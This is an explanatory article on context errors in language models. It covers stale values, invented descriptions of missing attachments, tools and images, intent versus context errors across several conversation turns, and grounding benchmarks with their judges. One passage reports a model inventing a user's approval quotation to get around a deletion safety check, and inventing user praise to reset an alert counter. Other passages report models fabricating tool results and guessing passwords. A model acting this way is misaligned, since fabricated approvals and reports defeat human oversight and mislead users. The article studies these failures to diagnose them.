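
The overall scores are also hard to interpret. InternVL3.5 came first with 28.5 percent but scored zero on the financial reports because they exceeded its context window. On multiple-choice questions about scientific figures, which make up almost a third of the tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus got 8.9 percent right. Random guessing would do better even with ten options, so the model may have failed partly because of the answer format.

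### What helps

Marking old values as outdated seems to work when there are few of them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined EU laws, internet standards and retracted research, where the faulty original often stays online after the correction. Larger models chose the corrected version when a label in the prompt pointed to it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes a similar result from Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in which larger models did better if the context stated when the old evidence stopped applying.

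Labels and instructions had little effect in Wang and Sun's experiments, where notes in the text marked most of the earlier values as outdated. Those models were older and the text contained far more competing values, and either difference could explain the result.

Removing outdated values before the model reads the text avoids the problem, as long as nobody needs the old values. The novelist who asked what had changed needed both versions. Software could keep old values in a separate history and supply them only for questions about changes.

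Judging by Llama 4 Maverick's results, a user who needs 46 current values should also request them a few at a time. Grouping the records by subject may help too. When Wang and Sun put all the updates for each category together instead of mixing the categories, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed.

More reasoning helps models use scattered records. GPT-5.4 solved about 15 percent of the everyday tasks at low reasoning effort and 22 percent at the highest, though the highest effort used far more text. Elaborate ways of managing the context have helped less. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* compared twelve existing methods on CL-bench with simply giving the model the whole context and found only limited gains.

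Forcing an agent to look for revisions can even backfire. In *OfficeQA Pro*, this often led to repeated searches that filled the context window, until the agents lost track of results they had already checked. It would be safer for the archive's maintainers to link each correction to the original. In Orrin's case, a note beside the 5,100 in the annual report could give the new figure and the date of the correction, so a model that finds the old number also finds the right one.

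## Describing material that was never supplied

A model can also report on a document it never received. Suppose a user writes, "I've attached Orrin's cash flow statement. How much cash did the company generate?", but the upload fails. If the model replies that the statement shows €3.9 million, it has invented the figure rather than misread it, because it never received the statement.

This is still a context error, because the answer makes a false statement about what the context contains. The software caused the failed upload, but the model should have replied "I don't see an attachment" instead of writing as if the file had arrived. The error remains even if the figure is correct. A model might know a company's cash flow from training, but "the attached statement shows €3.9 million" would still be false, and the user would wrongly believe that the model had checked the file.

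Anthropic calls such errors input hallucinations, as distinct from factual hallucinations, which are invented facts about the world.

### Missing tools and missing attachments

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool to do it. The model should say so instead of making up a result. In the other set, the prompt refers to something that isn't there: an attachment, the text meant to replace a template placeholder, or an earlier conversation that never took place. The model should point out what is missing and ask for it.

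*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card, lists the results by model. Mythos Preview invented nothing on 84.8 percent of the prompts with a missing tool (about 76 failures) and 93.8 percent of those with missing context (about 31 failures). Among earlier Claude models, Haiku 4.5 did best on missing tools, with 61.8 percent, and Sonnet 4.6 did best on missing context, with 80.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 26.0 percent on missing tools. Anthropic's chart caption calls these numbers hallucination rates, but they must be the percentages of prompts without hallucinations, since Anthropic also writes that Mythos Preview hallucinated least.

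Anthropic had selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, so the comparison with that model is unfair, and none of these figures is a good estimate of how often the error occurs in ordinary use.

When they lacked a tool, earlier models frequently wrote out both a call to it and the result, as if a database or command line had responded. Mythos Preview consistently explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. An invented result can do more damage than an invented remark because the model may base its next steps on that result.

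Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later that spring, did better than Mythos Preview on missing tools, at 89.5 percent, and slightly worse on missing context, at 91.8 percent. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions a case from Anthropic's card in which a tool was available but returned nothing, and the model fabricated an elaborate report.

### A different measure in later models

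Anthropic then changed how it measured the problem. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, has a section on missing context but none on missing tools. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has no separate section on either.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported significantly fewer input hallucinations than in previous models. This result comes from an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model, in which one model tests another in a simulated situation, for example by playing the user or inventing tool outputs. A judge model then scores the tested model's behavior on several dozen scales, including input hallucination.

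The audit defines the term more broadly than the April test did, to include misrepresenting files, tool results and earlier messages that do exist. Its score therefore also covers many of the errors in the previous sections. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the choice of scenarios. They do show an improvement, but they can't be converted into a new figure for the two sets of 500 prompts.

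Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use still found rare cases of invented user messages. In one case, software required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation, "Bypass limit for deletes please", that the user had never written. Anthropic lists this among attempts to work around safety checks, so the model may have made up the approval to get past the check rather than out of confusion about the conversation. In another case, the model had to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

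### Images that nobody uploaded

Models that accept pictures make the same error with photographs and medical scans. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. They counted a "mirage" whenever a model described the missing image without expressing doubt or saying it was making an assumption. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions testers commonly use, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 percent for most models.

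The descriptions were detailed, down to license plate numbers and expiration dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. A patient whose skin photo failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

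Removing the images did surprisingly little harm to the models' test scores. Asadi and colleagues calculated

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images.

A model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly with the images and 60 percent without them has a mirage score of 75 percent. Across six widely used tests, four leading models had average mirage scores of 70 to 80 percent. Much of the models' apparent skill at reading images can therefore come from clues in the questions and general knowledge.

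To test how much such clues could help, the researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those written for the real images.

A high mirage score doesn't prove that a model ignores images when it has them, since a model that can guess the answer without a scan may still use the scan when it is supplied. As with documents, though, a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the image.

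In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found similar rates in a broader sample. They tested 14 models on 19,004 examples in ten subject areas, and the models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57.3 to 75.0 percent of cases. The examples included blank and unrelated images, where the model received a picture that could not answer the question. If a model describes a lung in a blank image, its statement about the context is as false as if it had received no image.

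### Why models answer anyway

Asking about missing material as if it were there encourages a model to describe it. "What does the attached scan show?" presupposes a scan, so an answer that describes one fits the question better than an answer that says there isn't one. In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. It answered less accurately than when the same question implied that an image was there, although it had no image in either case. The researchers suggest that an explicit request to guess makes a model more cautious, whereas a question that implies there is an image makes it behave as if it had one.

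Training texts probably contribute to this problem. People rarely publish replies saying that an attachment is missing, since the sender usually sends the file again. Published emails and forum posts often lose their attachments, while replies discussing the files survive. A model trained on such texts may learn that "see attached" comes before a description of the file, whether or not the file is there.

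Vision-language models, which process both images and text, have a similar gap in their training. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), they are never taught how to respond to a blank or mismatched image, so they answer as if they had filled in the image from the question.

Grading can make this worse. A grader that checks only the final answer will sometimes reward a model for guessing, but never for asking for the missing file. The high scores without images suggest that guessing could often earn a reward.

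Anthropic found a related problem in the training of Mythos 5.1. A small share of the tasks presented a login screen but gave the model no password, so they rewarded guessing common ones such as "admin123". When Anthropic later tested Mythos 5.1 and earlier models on other tasks, every model guessed at passwords every time. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. The example shows how a few tasks with a missing input can teach a model to carry on without it, although guessing a password isn't a false statement about the context.

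### Noticing what has been removed

A model can also fail to detect that part of a document is missing, such as when someone pastes Orrin's annual report without the footnote that defines operating profit. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this problem. Models received an original text and a copy with about 10 percent of the lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 examples used poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The two versions together averaged 5,000 tokens, or about 12 pages.

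The researchers scored the answers by F1, which here is

F1 = 2 × correct lines / (lines listed + lines missing).

If ten lines are missing and the model lists twelve, eight of them correctly, it scores 16/22, or 73 percent. A model that copied out the whole 100-line poem would include all ten missing lines but score only 20/110, or 18 percent.

These are some of the scores, in percent:

| | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
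|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Mixtral had a perfect score on a needle test of the same length. To compare finding text with noticing its absence more directly, Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code instead of deleting lines. Three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found almost all the insertions in the poems and scored at least 86.2 percent on the code. Their scores were on average 56.9 percent lower when they had to find deletions.

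Unexpectedly, models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suspect that when many lines are deleted, several in a row are often gone, so a model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that is still in the edited version. Isolated gaps interrupt this copying more often.

All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and reasoning already helped some of them, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The proposed explanation, that a deleted line leaves no token in the copy to attend to, may stay relevant longer. If a model attends to the copy to check for the line, its attention goes to other tokens, and it may get no clear signal that the line is missing.

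To test this explanation, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2 to 62.1 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, but less. The results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also show how many gaps there are and where, which would make the task easier for a person too.

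A model that does well on AbsenceBench could still describe a file that never arrived. In AbsenceBench, the model has the complete original and is told that lines may be missing. When an upload fails, it has only the user's reference to the file and must detect the problem without being asked.

### What helps

Software can detect many gaps before the model answers. It can check whether an upload succeeded and whether a template still contains a placeholder. It can also compare two versions of a document line by line, which solves AbsenceBench exactly. Software could then state the gap in the context, such as by adding "Attachments: none". Markers helped models in AbsenceBench, which suggests that this would work, although none of these studies tried it with missing attachments.

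After the model answers, a program can compare the model's claims with the record of what happened. If the model reports the result of a database query but the record contains no query, the model invented the result. The same check would have caught the made-up approval for the deletion, since no message from the user contained those words.

Images are harder to check, because a blank or mismatched picture still counts as a successful upload. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a model's answer alone doesn't show whether it used the image, so the paper's test compares answers given with and without the image. This is similar to removing a cited document and asking again.

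Miah and colleagues use a separate image model to judge whether the image fits the question, and withhold the answer if it doesn't. This reduced unsupported answers to 7.5 percent of cases. The method correctly classified 83.5 percent of images as related, unrelated or blank, so it can also withhold answers when the image does fit.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* instead trains the model to refuse when the image can't support an answer. This eliminated invented answers about blank images. The remaining errors mostly involved images of the right kind but the wrong subject, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The trained model also refused to answer some questions about valid images.

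## Misreading the material and misreading the request

In most of the errors described so far, the model understood the question but misread or misused the evidence. In an intent error, it reads the evidence correctly but answers a different question from the one the user meant. The two are easy to confuse because the user sees a wrong answer either way.

Suppose the Orrin packet gives an exchange rate of $1.10 per euro, and a user asks for "revenue in dollars". If the model replies "$48.2 million", it has understood the request but labeled euros as dollars, which is a context error. Now suppose the annual report has a second table for Orrin's Danish subsidiary, with revenue of €12.3 million. A user asks for "revenue", meaning the subsidiary's, and the model replies "€48.2 million", the figure for the whole group. It has read the table correctly but answered about the wrong company, which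 is an intent error. The model isn't necessarily to blame, because a human assistant might have given the same answer if nothing in the conversation pointed to the subsidiary.

### Two tests

A tester can check whether a model misread the request or the evidence by changing one and keeping the other fixed. In the request test, the tester spells out the request, for example by asking "What was the Danish subsidiary's revenue in 2025, in euros?" In the evidence test, the tester rewrites the evidence to make it harder to misread, for example by replacing "48,200" with "group revenue, 2025: €48.2 million".

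| Request test | Evidence test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Error disappears | Error remains | Intent error |
| Error remains | Error disappears | Context error |
| Error disappears | Error disappears | Unclear, because either change is enough |
| Error remains | Error remains | Both errors at once, or another fault such as wrong arithmetic |

If neither change works alone, the tester should try them together. Suppose the user wants the subsidiary's revenue in dollars and gets "$48.2 million", a figure for the wrong company and in the wrong currency. Spelling out the request might correct only the company and produce "$12.3 million", while labeling the evidence might correct only the currency and produce "$53.0 million". The model would then need both changes to give the right answer, $13.5 million.

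The tests are least informative when both changes help, partly because a fuller request can contain hints about the evidence. If a model misses Brandt's warning when asked what could hurt sales, it may find the warning when asked what Brandt said about the largest customer. The fuller request corrects the answer, but the original mistake was overlooking a passage, which is a context error. Rewriting the evidence can likewise hide a misunderstanding of the request. If the tester supplies only the subsidiary's table, the model will give the subsidiary's revenue without having understood which company the user meant. The full request should therefore state what the user meant and add nothing else from the documents, and the rewritten evidence should keep every plausible alternative.

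Chance can also make both changes appear to help. If a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, two changes that do nothing will both seem to fix an error in 36 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6). The tester should run the original and each changed version several times.

### Sorting thousands of wrong answers

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a model to sort existing wrong answers by cause. Their method, ErrorMap, produced a list of error types, ErrorAtlas, from about 7,000 wrong answers. The answers came from 83 models and 35 sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine, programming and tables.

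The method has four steps:

1. A judge model receives the question, the wrong answer, the official answer if there is one, and up to three right answers from other models.
2. It lists what a right answer needs and checks the wrong answer against each item.
3. It identifies the first major error and describes it in a short label, such as "Incomplete solution set".
4. A model groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it sees more labels, and assigns each error to one of them.

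The result was 17 categories:

| Category | Percent of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.56 |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.50 |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.09 |
| Incorrect identification | 8.98 |
| Computation error | 8.45 |
| Output formatting error | 7.70 |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | 7.06 |
| Factual error | 5.72 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.03 |
| Counting or enumeration error | 4.65 |
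| Answer selection error | 4.39 |
| Naming or symbol error | 3.16 |
| Tool or API usage error | 2.83 |
| Unit conversion error | 1.82 |
| Inappropriate refusal | 1.39 |
| False positive detection | 1.02 |
| Error detection failure | 0.70 |

Misread specifications were about six times as common as unit errors. These figures are shares of failures, not error rates, and they depend on the questions. On three difficult sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, misread specifications made up only 6 percent of failures, while logical errors made up 35 percent. Unit errors would probably be more common in a collection with more financial tables, as they were in Nandula's test.

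The categories don't separate intent errors from context errors. One of the paper's examples of a misinterpreted question uses a 1931 speech in which Stalin lists the foreign powers that had beaten a backward Russia. DeepSeek-V3 had to choose which later Soviet foreign policy decision this history best supported. It chose the launch of Sputnik, but the official answer was the creation of the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance. The judge wrote that the model had misinterpreted the passage's emphasis, which would be a context error. But launching a satellite is hardly a foreign policy decision, so the model may also have misread the question.

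The largest category is just as mixed. Asked what the Parkinson's drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but the official answer also listed a dozen inactive ingredients. The judge recorded a missing element, although the model may have misjudged how much the user wanted to know. In another case, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three solutions to an equation but gave only one in its final answer. It had understood the question, so it misread neither the material nor the request.

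A second model accepted 91 percent of the judge's analyses, but when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions and compared 100 results by hand, the error label differed in a quarter of them. A judge that picks only the first major error also can't record that a model misread both the request and the evidence.

### An instruction split over several messages

People often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lowers models' performance, using 600 instructions for six kinds of task. In one instruction, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. The researchers split this problem into five parts, starting with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"

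They gave the models three versions of each instruction: the original, a list of all its parts in one message, and a conversation with at most one part per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which part to reveal next. The conversation ended when the model gave a right answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Ten runs of each version with 15 models produced more than 200,000 conversations.

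GPT-4.1 was one of the strongest models in the study. Its scores, out of 100, were:

| Task | Original | List | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of many documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

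Splitting the instruction lowered scores by an average of 39 percent across all the models. When the models received the same pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so the drop can't be due to information lost in the splitting.

Most of the damage was to reliability. For each instruction, the researchers calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

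unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 percent but more than doubled unreliability. The models could often still do the task, but they might succeed in one conversation and fail in the next when given the same instruction.

Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then build on it. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

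Splitting a task across several messages doesn't by itself make models do worse. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document into English two sentences at a time, the models did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Each new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones, but when the task is to write a program, a new requirement can make everything written so far wrong.

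The simulated users were more cooperative than real ones, because they always eventually supplied all the information. But they also added only one detail per message, which is unusual. When the researchers split a small set of complex instructions into different numbers of parts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with as few as two parts.

### Repeats with newer models

Newer models still have this problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. The simulated users didn't change their minds during a conversation, and Laban expects larger losses with people who do.

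Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, added a search step. They split 750 questions that each required several facts across multiple messages, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Answer quality fell by 11.7 percent on average when the software searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3 percent when it searched with only the latest one. These losses aren't directly comparable with Laban's because the tasks and models differ.

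Handa and Azad distinguish two causes. Sometimes the conversational wording made the search worse, which is a retrieval failure. In other cases the search found the evidence over the course of the conversation, but the model didn't combine it correctly. Some of these apparent context errors may have a different cause, because in their setup the model kept the earlier messages but received only the passages from the latest search. A passage found early on could therefore be missing when the model gave its final answer.

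### Are these intent errors or context errors?

The user's wishes are part of the context, so the two definitions overlap. If a user asks for amounts in dollars in the first message and the model answers in euros five messages later, the model has both misunderstood the request and failed to use information it received.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the losses are mainly intent errors. They divide success into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

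P(right answer | conversation) = Σ P(right answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. Suppose a model solves a task 90 percent of the time when it understands the request, and never otherwise. If it understands the request 65 percent of the time, it succeeds in only 59 percent of conversations (0.9 × 0.65), although its ability to do the task hasn't changed.

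Their remedy is a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant answers. The second model follows guidelines drawn from earlier failures, such as not assuming a user is satisfied unless they have approved the previous solution. Rewriting the conversation significantly reduced the losses, which supports their view that misunderstood requests are a large part of the problem.

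Their theoretical argument is weaker. They argue that larger models and better training alone can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. The early messages do lack it, but by the end of Laban's conversations the user has supplied all of it. They also describe a constant loss of about 60 percent across models, but 60 percent is roughly the share of performance the models kept.

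The losses in the snowball problem don't all fit one label. "He's trying to get to 60 total" explains what the user means by "ready", so a model that assumes a different target makes an intent error. If it later ignores the message that gives the target, the case is mixed. The melting rate is a fact about the situation, so leaving it out is an ordinary context error. A model that does this has interpreted the question correctly but overlooked part of the evidence, and it will answer three hours instead of five.

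The document summaries, which the models updated as the user supplied new documents in each message, contain evidence of the same problem. After eight messages, 20 percent of the citations were to documents from the last message and only 8 percent to those from the second. The models gave less weight to some documents, probably without misreading the request to cover them all.

Laban and colleagues also ran something close to the request test. At the end of the conversation, they restated every part of the instruction in one message and let the model try again. On four of the tasks, the average scores were:

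| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Split instruction | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, then restated in full | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| List in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

Restating the request recovered about half of the performance lost when the instruction was split rather than given as a list. The rest was still lost, even though the latest message contained the complete request. The main difference from a new conversation was the earlier exchange, which included the models' own wrong attempts, so the models were probably still relying on those attempts. A model that treats its own guess as the user's requirement has misread its context by confusing who said what.

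The recovered half is harder to classify because restating the request both makes it clearer and repeats old details at the end of the context, where a model may find them more easily. The improvement would look the same whether the model had misunderstood the user or overlooked an earlier message.

A similar problem arises when a user adds an instruction while the model is working. OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes took such a message for a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the Orrin packet with amounts in dollars and then add, "Mention the correction too." If the model writes only about the correction, it has mistaken an addition for a replacement, which is an intent error. If it writes the whole summary but gives the amounts in euros, it may have understood the addition but lost the earlier constraint.

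If the user stated the wish in an earlier message and the model failed to apply it, the case is best counted as a mix of context error and intent error, because the model failed to use information in its context and that information was part of the request. If the user never stated the wish, it is only an intent error.

### Why the remedies differ

A clarifying question is a good remedy when the request is unclear. If a request for revenue could mean the group's or the Danish subsidiary's, the model can ask the user which one they want. Asking doesn't help with a lost table header, because a model that has overlooked "€ thousands" has no reason to ask about the unit, and if the search step cut off the header, the user may not know the unit either. The remedy for a lost header is to restore it or put the unit beside each number. This wouldn't help the user who wanted the subsidiary's revenue,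 because the group's figure would be correctly labeled but still the wrong figure.

Too many questions annoy users, and Liu and colleagues note that users usually expect at least a provisional answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from the context and asks only when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue with other work while it waits for a reply. A model can also state its assumption, as in "Group revenue was €48.2 million; the Danish subsidiary's was €12.3 million." This takes the user less time than answering a question and makes a misunderstanding visible.

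When Laban's team told GPT-4o that users might not supply everything at once and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Minimizing the randomness of the model's output made it almost perfectly consistent on complete instructions, but with split instructions its best and worst runs still differed by about 30 points.

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result. This addresses both parts of a mixed case, since the new conversation contains the full request and none of the old wrong answers. The user should check the consolidated request first, because the model may include its own assumptions or leave out a constraint. The user also has to add any documents to the new conversation, and a table that was missing its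 heading will still be missing it.

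## How context errors are measured

Rewording the request or the evidence can reveal the cause of one wrong answer, but testers need to measure errors across hundreds or thousands of answers to compare models or decide which part of a system to repair. A program can grade answers to questions that have one right answer. MRCR's grader compares characters, and a well-designed grader for financial questions checks the unit before the number. Summaries and explanations have no single right wording, so people or other models have to judge them, and these judges also make mistakes.

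### Locating the step that fails

Suppose a tester writes 100 questions about packets like Orrin's, such as "What was the operating margin?", and asks a model each question in three versions:

| What the model receives | In Orrin's case | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The full context | All four documents | 60% |
| Only the needed passages | The table and the correction | 80% |
| The needed facts, stated plainly | "Revenue was €48.2 million and the corrected operating profit €4.7 million" | 90% |

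The gain of 20 points from removing the other documents suggests that the model often overlooked the right passages or used the wrong ones. The further gain of 10 points suggests that it also misread passages, such as by missing "thousands" or using the old profit. The last 10 percent of answers are wrong even when the model is given plain facts, so the cause may be arithmetic, a misunderstood question or a mistake in the official answers.

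These differences don't prove what caused the errors. Removing documents shortens the text, takes away distractors and moves the evidence closer to the question, all at once. It also means the tester, not the model, has done some of the work of deciding which documents matter. Stating the facts plainly may help the model find them as well as read them, especially if the new sentence repeats words from the question.

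Each gain is also a net figure. The rise from 60 to 80 could mean that 20 answers improved, or that 25 improved and 5 got worse because the shorter context lacked something useful. Chance also affects the gains. If the tester had used a different set of 100 questions for each version, the margin of error on the 10-point gain would be about 10 points. Asking the same questions in every version makes the comparison more reliable.

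### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others. To measure this, a person or a model judge can check it in three steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Look in the source for the evidence on each claim.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source.

Suppose a model writes, "Orrin made an operating profit of €4.7 million on revenue of $48.2 million. Adler, who joined in 2019, expects sales to grow."

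| Claim | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit was €4.7 million | Supported | The correction, with the unit from the report |
| Revenue was $48.2 million | Contradicted | The table is in euros |
| Adler joined in 2019 | Absent | None |
| Adler expects sales to grow | Supported | The transcript |

Adler may really have joined in 2019, but the model didn't get this from the packet. Splitting the text into claims also needs care, because a judge that shortens the last claim to "sales will grow" drops the speaker and can no longer detect a misattribution. Citation precision and recall rely on the same kind of check, but count only the cited documents as evidence.

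A high score per claim can hide a much lower score per answer. If an answer contains ten claims, each has a probability of 0.98 of being supported, and the claims are independent, the probability that the whole answer is supported is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If each claim in an answer independently has a 98 percent chance of being supported, about 18 percent of ten-claim answers contain at least one unsupported claim. With twenty claims, the share rises to 33 percent, so a model that writes longer answers can look worse without being less accurate per claim. Claims in real answers aren't independent, however, and a model that misses "€ thousands" in its context may get every figure wrong. If all ten claims were always right or wrong together, 98 percent of answers would be fully supported.

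### FACTS Grounding

An answer fails FACTS Grounding if any claim in it lacks support. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the test with 1,719 examples. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The subjects include finance, medicine and law. The writers avoided requests that needed mathematics or expert knowledge. This keeps most arithmetic errors out of the results but also excludes much of what a financial analyst would ask.

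*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has the same requests but new judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each give one verdict on the whole answer. They also disqualify answers that avoid the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" may be faithful to the report, but it gives no reason. A model's score is the average of the two judges' percentages.

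These are some of the December 2025 scores, most of which have a margin of error of about two points:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

In March 2026, the newsletter writer Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 was leading with 76.17 percent. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

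The grounding score is easy to confuse with the overall FACTS score, which also covers questions about images, questions from memory and web searches. Claude Opus 4.5 has an overall score of only 51.3, mainly because it scored 30.6 on questions from memory, which don't involve reading a document.

### Vectara's summary leaderboard

Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. The company sells software that detects and corrects such errors, so it benefits if customers believe the errors are common. It also grades the summaries with its commercial detector, HHEM.

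The current version of the leaderboard, from late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, ranging from news stories to technical manuals. The model must summarize each article using only its text, in at most a fifth of its length. HHEM scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to be higher for longer ones. Gemini 3 Pro failed 31 percent of the examples in FACTS Grounding, more than twice its rate here. The two tests use different tasks and judges, so neither number is the model's general error rate.

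When calculating error rates, Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarize. Its main ranking at launch required an answer rate of at least 95 percent, but refusals within that limit can still distort the results. For example, if a model would get 100 of 1,000 summaries wrong but declined 50 of those 100, its error rate would fall from 10 to 5.3 percent.

The detector's accuracy is a bigger concern. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, describes the limitations of existing detectors and proposes an alternative, FaithJudge. FaithJudge gives a model judge examples of errors that people have already marked, which substantially improved automatic evaluation. The newer leaderboard still relies on HHEM.

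### How well model judges agree with people

To choose the judges for FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues compared several models with human ratings of 320 answers. The published precision and recall imply that people had rated 252 answers as sound and 68 as faulty, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Faulty answers caught, of 68 | Sound answers wrongly flagged, of 252 | Agreement with people |
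|---|---|---|---|
| **Second version** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| **First version** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 29 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 54 | 67.8% |

Agreement with people is a misleading measure here. A judge that approved every answer would agree with people 78.8 percent of the time without catching any faulty ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest agreement in the comparison, yet it missed 58 of the 68 faulty answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the new judges by the average of two F1 scores, one for sound answers and one for faulty ones.

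Changing the judges alone can move scores by many points. On these 320 answers, the old judges would have given an average score of 86 percent and the new ones 70 percent, while people approved 79 percent. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists Google's own figure of 87.8 percent for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version. The released model scored 74.2 percent on the second version, which uses the same requests. Most of that drop probably comes from stricter judges rather than a worse model.

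False alarms also limit how high a model can score. The new judges rejected 17 and 27 percent of the sound answers. At those rates, a model that never made a mistake would score about 78 percent, while GPT-5.2 scored 76. The true ceiling could be higher, because the judges may raise fewer false alarms on better-written answers, and some of the answers they rejected may contain errors that the human raters missed. Still, the gap between GPT-5.2's score and 100 percent can't be read as the share of its answers with errors.

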